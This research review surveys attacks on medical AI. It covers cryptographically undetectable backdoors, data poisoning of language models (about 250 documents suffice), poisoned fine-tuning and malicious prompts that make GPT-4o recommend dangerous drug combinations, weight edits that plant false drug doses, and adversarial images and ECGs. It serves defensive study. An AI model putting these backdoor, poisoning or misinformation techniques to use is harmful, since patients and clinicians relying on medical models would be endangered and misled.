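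This makes the guarantee usable again, but somebody has to defend the belief about complexity. A specialist may know that risk rises steadily with a biomarker, but it is much harder to say what counts as an unnatural rule for reading a chest X-ray. Blum and Saless also consider measures based on the patient's distance from the point where the diagnosis would change. Under these measures, it is "unnatural" to call someone ill when all the patients most like her are healthy. The general method has to refit the model for every new patient, but they give much faster procedures for some simple classes.

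### Numerical predictions

Many medical models predict a number, such as a blood pressure or a drug dose, and can rarely guarantee one exact value. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) works out the full set of values that remain possible, assuming a limit on how steeply the true answer can change between similar patients.

In one of their examples, three records have values of 10, −10 and 0, and at most one is corrupt. The values could be three past patients' changes in blood pressure after a drug. Any two patients' changes are assumed to differ by at most one unit for each unit of distance between the patients, where distance measures how unlike they are. A new patient is at distance 1 from each of the first two patients and at distance 10 from the third. The first two are therefore at most 2 apart, so their true values cannot differ by 20, and one of their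 records must be corrupt. The third record must then be genuine, which puts the new patient's value between −10 and 10. Combined with the other genuine record, this narrows the value to between 9 and 10 if that record is 10, or between −10 and −9 if it is −10.

A model that averaged the records would predict no change, which is impossible under either interpretation. An ordinary error margin around zero would also be misleading, because the possible values form two separate ranges. Blum and Nguyen give a procedure that finds the exact ranges. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records and the fourth power of the number of corrupt ones, so it is practical if corruption is rare. Their main assumption is that every uncorrupted record fits the true rule exactly. This suits medicine poorly, because two uncorrupted blood pressure readings from the same patient often differ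 by several units.

### A backdoor that no query reveals

All these guarantees assume that the hospital, or someone it trusts, trains the model. Many hospitals buy a finished model and can only test it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing cannot rule out a backdoor.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its manufacturer. The signer uses a secret key to turn a message into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but producing a valid one without the secret key would take impossibly long. The backdoored model runs a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier, treating one part of the input as a message and another part as its possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the model returns the classifier's answer.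 When the signature is valid, the check overrides that answer. Someone with the secret key can therefore choose the result for any input by altering it very slightly so that it contains a valid signature.

A hospital could run a million scans through the backdoored model and expect none to contain a valid signature by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The backdoored model's sensitivity, specificity and calibration would match the original's. Someone who intercepted several triggered scans still could not make a new one.

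The result also limits what a hospital can learn by testing a purchased model for robustness. A supplier with a training method that produces perfectly robust models could instead deliver a backdoored version in which every scan has a nearby altered copy that the model misreads. No efficient test based on queries would distinguish the backdoored model from the robust one. High accuracy under the hospital's own test attacks would show that ordinary attackers fail, but the supplier could still use the backdoor to make the model misread a scan.

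The proof rests on a mathematical assumption that most of modern cryptography also relies on, so the assumption is unlikely to be the weak point. The more important limit is that the proof assumes an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from an engineer who opens the model file, and that engineer might notice it.

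### Inspectors who can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two simple kinds of network, one built on random cosine features and one with a single hidden layer, can contain a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Finding the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers and computer scientists believe are intractable. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one can be used by anyone who sees a single triggered input next to its original, because they can then trigger the model on any other input.

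These networks are far simpler than those that read medical images, and later papers have tried to close the gap:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any network, provided that suppliers routinely scramble their models with a strong form of cryptography before release. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.
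- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a similar result for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, although they prove only that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from a version of the original with added noise.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, treat deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector to detect the backdoor.

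The backdoor in the last of these papers lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, whereas most backdoors make nearly identical inputs produce different ones. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 result for cosine networks, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder, so that backdoor is hidden but gives the supplier no special power.

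Nobody has shown that a typical medical image model, exactly as its supplier trained it, can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection of its weights would find. A hospital that can inspect the weights is therefore in a better position than one that can only send queries to a supplier's server, but it still has no proof that its inspection would find a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

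A hospital could require the supplier to prove that it trained the model honestly. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The hospital would also have to control the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. The approach works only if the supplier provides computing power for an agreed procedure, so it does not help a hospital that is paying for the supplier's expertise in designing one.

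Further training on local data is no more dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers as before but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of further training.

One proposed alternative is to neutralise the backdoor each time the model runs. The hospital adds random noise to many copies of a scan and averages the model's answers. If the trigger is much smaller than the noise, the original scan and the triggered one get almost the same averaged answer, no matter how the supplier built the model. But the hospital has to guess the trigger's size, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. A supplier who knows the noise level can also design a trigger that still works.

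Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) state more bluntly in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this kind of smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. A supplier who wants to harm a particular patient can make the model wrong about her scan and every scan close to it, while hardly changing the model's overall accuracy. Averaging the model's predictions over those scans then gives the same wrong answer.

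The 2024 paper offers an alternative that it compares to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of questions, and somebody needs the sum of x and y. She picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of error, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 45%. If she repeats this with many different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. Whoever planted the errors cannot target her sum, because she never asks the program for x + y directly.

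The same defence could work for some medical risk scores. If the true score is close to a weighted sum of blood results, the hospital can query the model on randomly drawn patients whose results combine to give the real patient's, then combine their scores in the same way. Each query looks like an ordinary patient, and the hospital's own validation study shows that the model is usually right about ordinary patients. The defence does not require access to the model's weights, and its assumptions are only about the disease, which the supplier cannot change.

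Those assumptions are demanding. The proofs apply only when the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or a rule from a family of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. A short risk score might meet this condition. Nobody has shown that the relationship between a mammogram's pixels and cancer does, and it seems unlikely to.

### Reconstructing a backdoor from examples

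A supplier who controls the weights has more freedom than an attacker who can only add bad records to someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the second attacker cannot achieve the secrecy of a digital signature for the hidden rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The proof applies when information about that rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples.

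If an attacker can install the rule in the model by training it on labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the attacker could not have installed it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept part of each trigger rule secret. In one rule, the trigger was a high number at a secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. In that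 case, the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers, the average accuracies of attacker and defender were within two percentage points of each other.

Kaneko explains that this does not contradict the 2022 proofs, because the backdoors in those proofs enter through the weights or the random numbers. The result could help a hospital that trains its own model on outside records, but not one that buys a finished model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier could still insert a backdoor in either of those ways. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has crafted using a secret key.

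Even where the result applies, the defender needs examples labelled to show which inputs are triggers, and the proof does not show how to get them. Kaneko suggests deliberate attack exercises and investigations after an incident. Software that searches a model for likely triggers can also help. In one experiment, it supplied good enough examples when a trigger consisted of one or two pieces of text. When the trigger required ten pieces together, most reconstruction attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

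At the screening hospital, a triggered scan would probably look like any other, and its false negative would be one of about 50 missed cases among 10,000 patients. Staff might learn months later that a patient had been ill all along, but not that somebody had altered her scan. They would have to link several cases to the same attacker before they had any labelled triggers, and a few examples would not be enough to work out a complicated rule. In the secret-position experiment, defenders with 100 trigger examples scored only 51% to 59%.

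## Experiments on models that read images, signals and patient records

The strongest proofs apply to simple rules and short risk scores. For large medical networks, researchers usually attack the model with altered inputs and count its errors to find out how easily someone could mislead it. Even a very high count means little for a clinic if nobody could get those inputs into its system.

### Three image models and the motives for misleading them

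Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks because of the money at stake and the weaknesses of its technology. In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed the argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science* that relies on the earlier paper's experiments. For those experiments, the researchers built three models from public data: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in magnified photographs of skin.

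The researchers tested two kinds of change to the images. The first shifted each pixel by up to 0.02 in the units the model uses, which they judged too small for a person to see. The second covered part of the image with a visible patch carrying a calculated pattern. They designed each change once with full access to the model under attack and once with access only to a surrogate, a similar model that the attacker trains as a stand-in.

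| Images classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small pixel changes, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small pixel changes, surrogate only | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, surrogate only | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

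The last row is a control that used a patch cut from a real image. This patch caused far fewer errors, so most of the errors came from the calculated pattern rather than the covered tissue. The attacks also raised the models' confidence. When the attacker had full access to the model and made small pixel changes, average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images.

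Someone making the small pixel changes would have to edit each file after the camera saves it and before the model reads it. The patch works on any image, so Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could attach one to the camera lens, which would alter every photograph before the camera saved it. However, they tested patches only by adding them to stored images, and anyone who looked at the photograph would see the patch.

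The *Science* article gives mostly financial motives for doing this. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers increasingly use software to decide which claims to pay. If an insurer required a melanoma model to confirm that a mole needed removal, a dishonest dermatologist could alter photographs of harmless moles. In the article's illustration, a model classifies a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after an invisible change to the photograph.

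Insurers have the opposite incentive. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease, and that alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. A company testing a drug could alter the scans taken after treatment. Some motives are more sympathetic. A doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid might word the record so that an insurer's risk model doesn't block the prescription.

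Finlayson and colleagues cite billing practices as evidence that people would act on these motives. Some providers already "upcode", which means claiming for a more expensive service than the one they performed. In a less clear-cut case, the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse, and to bill for the component diseases instead. Finlayson and colleagues report that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but one might escape notice. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so if an attacker altered only those, a reviewer could not easily prove that an answer was wrong.

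### An attacker who does not have the model

In the 2018 surrogate tests, the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, were trained on the same medical images, and started from the same kind of pretrained network. Few outsiders would have such a close copy. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, varied each of these similarities separately.

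The study tested attacks on models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and spreading breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. The attacker could alter images before the target model received them but could not see the model's parameters or send it test queries. Each pixel could change by up to 1% of the full brightness range. This was the largest limit the researchers tried at which the changes still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image.

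Some models were pretrained, meaning they learned to sort ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before training on medical images. The others started from random numbers. The table gives the AUC, which falls below 0.5 when an attack makes a model rank healthy patients above sick ones.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pretrained: no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
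| Same architecture, same training images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same training images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Neither pretrained: no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients' images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other patients' images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

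Shared pretraining helped the attacker most on retinal photographs. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate cut a pretrained target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24, even though the two models had different architectures. Attacks built on a surrogate with the target's architecture but no pretraining cut it only to 0.80. Lymph-node images were an exception: attacks transferred less well between pretrained models, and pretraining had not improved accuracy either. Bortsova and colleagues suspect that where pretraining is useful, both models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so share more weaknesses.

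Training the surrogate on different data also protected the target, even though both sets of images came from the same collection. When neither retinal model was pretrained and both had the same architecture, training the surrogate on images from other patients raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56. Halving the number of those images raised it further, to 0.75. The attacker therefore does better with more training data, as well as with data similar to the target's.

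A control experiment on medical images confirms the arithmetic result from the 100-input risk score. Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the calculated changes among the pixels, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern. At the 1% limit, the shuffled changes lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01 on any of the three tasks.

If someone might have a reason to attack a system, the researchers recommend keeping its architecture and training data confidential and relying less on standard parts. They add that these measures should supplement other defences and should not reduce accuracy much. The second condition is hard to meet for retinal images, because dropping pretraining lowers the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, and this loss affects all patients even if no one attacks the system.

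Keeping training data private may not protect a pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained retinal model on only about 3,900 images, then attacked it using a pretrained surrogate trained on none of those images. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the two models had the same architecture and to 0.45 when they did not. When neither model was pretrained, the attack lowered the AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60, but the target model performed poorly even before the attack.

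Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which medical images were even more vulnerable than ordinary photographs. Bortsova and colleagues point out that one of these studies gave the attacker the whole model. In their own tests, the changes to the images became visible before the attacks reached full strength, and they conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack from outside. The near-total failures of 2018 therefore apply to an attacker who has the model or something very close to it.

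### Vision-language models

Each model in these experiments did one narrow task. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Developers train it on broad collections of images and text, so a hospital could use the same model for skin photographs, CT scans and much else.

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested four vision language models on images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. They had full access to MedGemma, a medical model that Google publishes openly, and more than 80% of their pixel-level attacks on it succeeded. They also attacked all four models using only three other image-and-text models as surrogates. These attacks succeeded 44% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 37% against MedGemma, 17%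 against Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% against its Claude 4 Sonnet.

With 18 cases, these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval around 44% runs from about 25% to 66%, and the one around 17% from about 6% to 39%, so the two could be closer than they look. The abstract does not report the limit on the pixel changes or the models' accuracy on the unaltered images, so we cannot tell from these rates whether the models are more or less robust than the older ones. The four models also ranked differently when the researchers hid written instructions in the input instead of altering pixels.

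As in earlier studies, an attacker who has the model's parameters usually succeeds, and anyone can download MedGemma's. An attacker who has only a surrogate model sometimes succeeds, and how often depends on the target. Surrogate attacks succeeded on almost every retinal photograph in 2018, but they succeeded less often on the commercial models. They worked more often on MedGemma than on either version of Claude, so medical training gave no obvious protection against altered pixels. As with the earlier pixel changes, someone would have to edit the image before the model received it.

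### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Small changes like those used to attack image models give that line square steps that no heart produces. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han, Hu and colleagues avoided these steps by averaging each change with its neighbours in time, which kept the altered line smooth. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), describes the experiment in detail.

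The researchers attacked a network that had won a public competition for classifying short single-lead ECG recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. They had full access to the network, which classified 88% of unaltered recordings correctly. The attack changed its diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly, reducing its accuracy to about 23%. The researchers altered atrial fibrillation recordings so that the network would classify them as normal, since that mistake could leave a patient without treatment.

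Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still showed the same class of rhythm. The network's new answers were therefore mistakes. Han and colleagues also added random noise to one altered recording 1,000 times, smoothed the results, and found that the network misread every copy. An attacker would not have to hit an exact set of values, and slight noise on the way to the model would not reliably undo the attack.

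An attacker must also get the altered tracing into a real system. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on data from a real device such as a smartphone. *ECGadv* (2019), another study of attacks on ECG models, considers an attacker who intercepts recordings on their way to a cloud diagnostic service. A person who submits her own recordings to an insurer or a drug trial would not need to intercept anything.

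### Plausible changes to a patient record

A limit such as "1% per pixel" works for images, because no single pixel decides a diagnosis, but it does not work for blood results. A 1% rise in a potassium result, from 4.0 to 4.04 millimoles per litre, disappears when the laboratory rounds to one decimal place. A rise to 6.5 changes only one number, and laboratories do report that value in very sick patients, but any doctor who saw it would act at once.

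To be plausible, a changed value in a record must also agree with the patient's other results. Blood acidity (pH), carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, for instance, are linked by a chemical equation. Typical healthy values are a pH of 7.40, a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 millimetres of mercury and 24 millimoles of bicarbonate per litre. If an attacker raises the carbon dioxide to 60 and leaves the bicarbonate alone, the equation gives a pH of about 7.22. The attacker must either change the pH to match, which makes the patient look seriously ill to anyone reading the chart, or leave the values inconsistent. Results must also fit the patient's history, since some measurements normally change slowly.

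Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack for data of this kind. Their target was a network that reads a patient's measurements over time and predicts whether she will die in hospital. They trained it on MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records, and gave the attacker full access. The attack looks for the altered record X′ that changes the prediction while keeping this penalty small:

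penalty = λ × (the sum of |X′ − X| over every entry in the record)

Here X is the original record and λ sets the weight of the penalty on changes. Penalizing absolute differences pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the attack changes only a few entries. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because many small ones could amount to a new illness. If an attack adds both high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither, the record no longer describes the same patient.

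The researchers found that a slight change to the record could make the network classify a dying patient as a survivor, especially if the original prediction was a close call. They wanted to help hospitals identify the entries that most easily change a prediction, so that staff can measure and type them most carefully. An honest mistake in one of these entries could do as much damage as an attack. Anyone permitted to edit the record could make such a change deliberately. But the penalty does not check whether the altered values agree with each other, so some of the changes it allows might look wrong to a clinician.

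*SurvAttack* (2024) tests an attack on models that rank patients by how urgently they are at risk. The attack needs no access to the models' internal workings. It uses structured medical knowledge to propose changes that are clinically compatible with the rest of a patient's record, then ranks them by their effect on the model, how well hidden they are and whether they make medical sense. The altered records made the models' predictions worse, even though the changes had to be clinically consistent.

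Making a model more robust would not help much against falsified laboratory values, because the number in a record is often the only evidence. If somebody replaces a normal glucose reading with a very high one and the model predicts high glucose, the prediction is reasonable given the false data, and a doctor would reach the same conclusion. An altered photograph of a melanoma, by contrast, still shows a melanoma, so a model that classifies it as harmless is wrong about the image itself.

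### False readings from a glucose sensor

People with type 1 diabetes often wear a sensor that sends glucose readings to a phone app by Bluetooth. A model predicts the patient's glucose over the next 30 or 60 minutes, and the app uses the prediction to suggest an insulin dose or control a pump. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low. In 2024, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues tested whether false sensor readings could make such a model predict high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or already low (*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*).

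The attacker in this study can change only the sensor readings, but he can also read the meals and insulin doses stored on the phone. He doesn't know the model's structure or parameters and has never seen its training data. The researchers call this a black-box attack, although their software for choosing false readings ranks candidates by the model's error, which requires access to the model's predictions. False readings had to lie between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. The upper limit was the highest value in the data.

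The model in the commercial app that inspired the study is not public, so the researchers used a published one, with recorded data from six patients. Before the attack, its root mean square prediction error averaged about 18 milligrams per decilitre. The false readings increased the error for every patient. When true glucose was normal, they produced a high prediction in 67% to 100% of fasting cases, depending on the patient, and in 44% to 98% of cases after meals, where the false reading had to be higher. When true glucose was low, which is the most dangerous case, the attack succeeded in 72% to 100% of fasting cases and 28% to 100% of cases after meals.

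For some patients, the model often did not predict high glucose even when it received high readings. This is more informative than the cases where it did, which are unsurprising. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a richer history made those patients' models harder to mislead. Six patients are too few to test that idea, but it suggests that a model can partly check one source of data against others. For example, a sensor reading of 200 is less believable if the patient has eaten nothing and has just taken insulin.

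The experiment altered stored data and did not involve a live sensor, phone or patient. The researchers relied on earlier work for the claim that somebody could intercept the Bluetooth connection, and they knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. Their attack route shows how the risk depends on several products at once. An attacker who can change the sensor readings can use data from the phone to choose false values that fit the patient's meals and doses. Someone who can only read the phone data seems to pose little danger, so a manufacturer testing the phone alone might reasonably rate the flaw as minor.

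Elnawawy and colleagues also examined the public documents for 20 FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning. For most, they found published attacks on the type of algorithm the device used or probably used, though they stress that this does not prove the device itself is vulnerable. They then looked for known flaws in the cameras, sensors and connections around each device. They found none in the retinal camera that supplies images to one product for detecting diabetic eye disease. But the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known weaknesses that could let an attacker alter the images before the diagnostic software received them.

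## Experiments on corrupted training data and on instructions hidden in a model's input

An attacker who wants to change an image model's output usually has to calculate an alteration to the image using the model or a close copy of it. With a language model, a false sentence can be enough, because the model learns from text and receives its instructions as text. The attacker can plant the sentence in the training data or in the records and messages the model receives in use.

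### Medical falsehoods in the training text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers copy much of this text from the public web, and nobody reads all of it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular pretraining dataset, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors.

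A share this small can matter because it is measured against all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with the attacker's subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 is about a particular drug. If one token in 100,000 belongs to false text about that drug, then a tenth of the training text about the drug is false.

The attacker still has to get the text into the training data. NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, reports that the researchers also showed how someone could hide fake articles in web pages, where visitors would not see them but software that gathers training text might collect them. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

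### Why more clean text may not dilute the poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. This made larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

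The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. The table compares that number with the number an attacker would need if the attack required control of 0.1% of the text, the share assumed in an earlier study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
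| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

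Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely factor is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the model unlearn the response. But extra clean records do dilute a fixed number of corrupt ones for the simple rules in the proofs about poisoning.

The pattern held in two further experiments. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The other experiment tested fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task. Raising the number of clean examples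 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

An attacker could easily put 250 documents on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of one common training collection. That is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues replaced.

It is less clear whether the backdoor would survive until a hospital used the model. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The behaviours were also simple, and none was medical. The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough to make a model recommend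 a particular drug to a particular kind of patient.

### A hypothetical attack on a radiology model

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, apply the idea of a fixed number of poisoned samples to hospitals. They describe a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of one million. In this scenario, the resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups. Because the errors resemble known inequalities in care, nobody suspects an attack until researchers review the outcomes years later.

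Abtahi and colleagues report no experiment. They present a framework that combines 41 earlier security studies with eight invented attack scenarios, which they label "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as medium in five of the scenarios and low in three. They estimate that an attack would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months.

The figure of 250 images is also an extrapolation. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of poisoned samples misled medical image models, but Souly and colleagues' evidence that the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows comes from language models. Image models might behave the same way, but testing this would require training several on datasets of different sizes.

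The framework is more useful for explaining who could carry out such an attack and why it might go unnoticed. Radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators add to training data as part of their jobs, so they could corrupt it without breaking into a system. Someone might have to compare patients across several hospitals to notice a pattern of missed cancers, and privacy law can make that difficult. The paper also proposes a defence that checks whether different models disagree, but nobody has validated it.

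### Poisoned fine-tuning

Companies that build medical products often fine-tune a general model on clinical examples, which gives an attacker a much smaller dataset to corrupt. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on patients' notes paired with harmful answers. The answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations, or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers also tried malicious prompts, which leave the training data clean but give the model a harmful instruction along with the note.

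These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on notes from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database:

| How often GPT-4o recommended | A vaccine | A dangerous drug combination | A CT scan | An MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.1% | 1.0% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| With a malicious prompt | 6.5% | 61.2% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Fine-tuned on clean answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 75.0% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 20.4% | 60.2% | 92.0% | 97.0% |

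Fine-tuning on clean answers also increased the number of scans, so the effect of poisoning is the difference between the last two rows. For CT, that is 17 percentage points rather than 28. The comparison matters much less for vaccines and drug combinations, because the attack reversed the model's usual advice. Openly published models responded similarly. After poisoned fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.3 recommended a dangerous drug combination for 94.5% of patients.

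Yang and colleagues found that this attack needed a substantial amount of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the fine-tuning set grew, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. This seems to conflict with the result that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough regardless of the amount of clean text.

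The difference may come from the attacker's goal. Souly and colleagues' backdoor responds to a phrase that clean examples rarely contain. Yang and colleagues wanted the model to give ordinary patients bad advice without a trigger, so every clean example that recommends a vaccine counteracts the poisoned ones. If so, an attacker needs only a few poisoned examples to plant a rare trigger, but needs enough to outweigh the correct examples when changing the advice for everybody. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

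### Editing facts in a finished model

An attacker who can change the model file doesn't need to poison any data. Research groups often download an open model from a public repository, adapt it and upload the new version for others to use, so a dishonest participant could upload a tampered one. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues altered individual medical facts in a model by changing only 1.1% of its weights, the parameters that link one part of the network to the next.

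The method relies on a theory of how these models store facts. In some layers, a drug's name works roughly like a key in a lookup table, and the layer returns information associated with it. A small change to the layer's weights can alter what it returns for one drug, with almost no effect on the other entries. In one of the paper's examples, an edited model gives the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) as 8,000 milligrams instead of 4,000, a dose that could damage a patient's liver.

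The researchers tested 1,025 false biomedical statements by editing them into models. The edited models were much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact and less likely to complete it with the true one, even when the question was worded differently. One edit made a model treat nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a remedy for high blood sugar. The model then gave fluent, consistent but false answers to other questions about the drug. In a separate test on questions from the US medical licensing examination, editing in false statements changed 36.0% of a small Llama 3 model's answers.

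These edits have no trigger, so anyone who asks about the altered fact can see the false answer. That makes them easier to find than a cryptographic backdoor, which no efficient series of questions would reveal. A hospital could ask a new model for the maximum dose of every drug on its formulary and compare the answers with the official doses. It would catch a change to one of those doses but miss a false statement about a drug interaction it hadn't thought to check.

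### Whether ordinary tests detect the change

Developers usually compare medical language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use. Han and colleagues found that their edits did not change perplexity on ordinary text.

If an examination has 1,000 questions and three are about vaccination, a model that gets all three wrong loses 0.3 percentage points. Two versions of the same model that nobody has tampered with can also differ by that much, so the overall score on a broad test may not reveal tampering.

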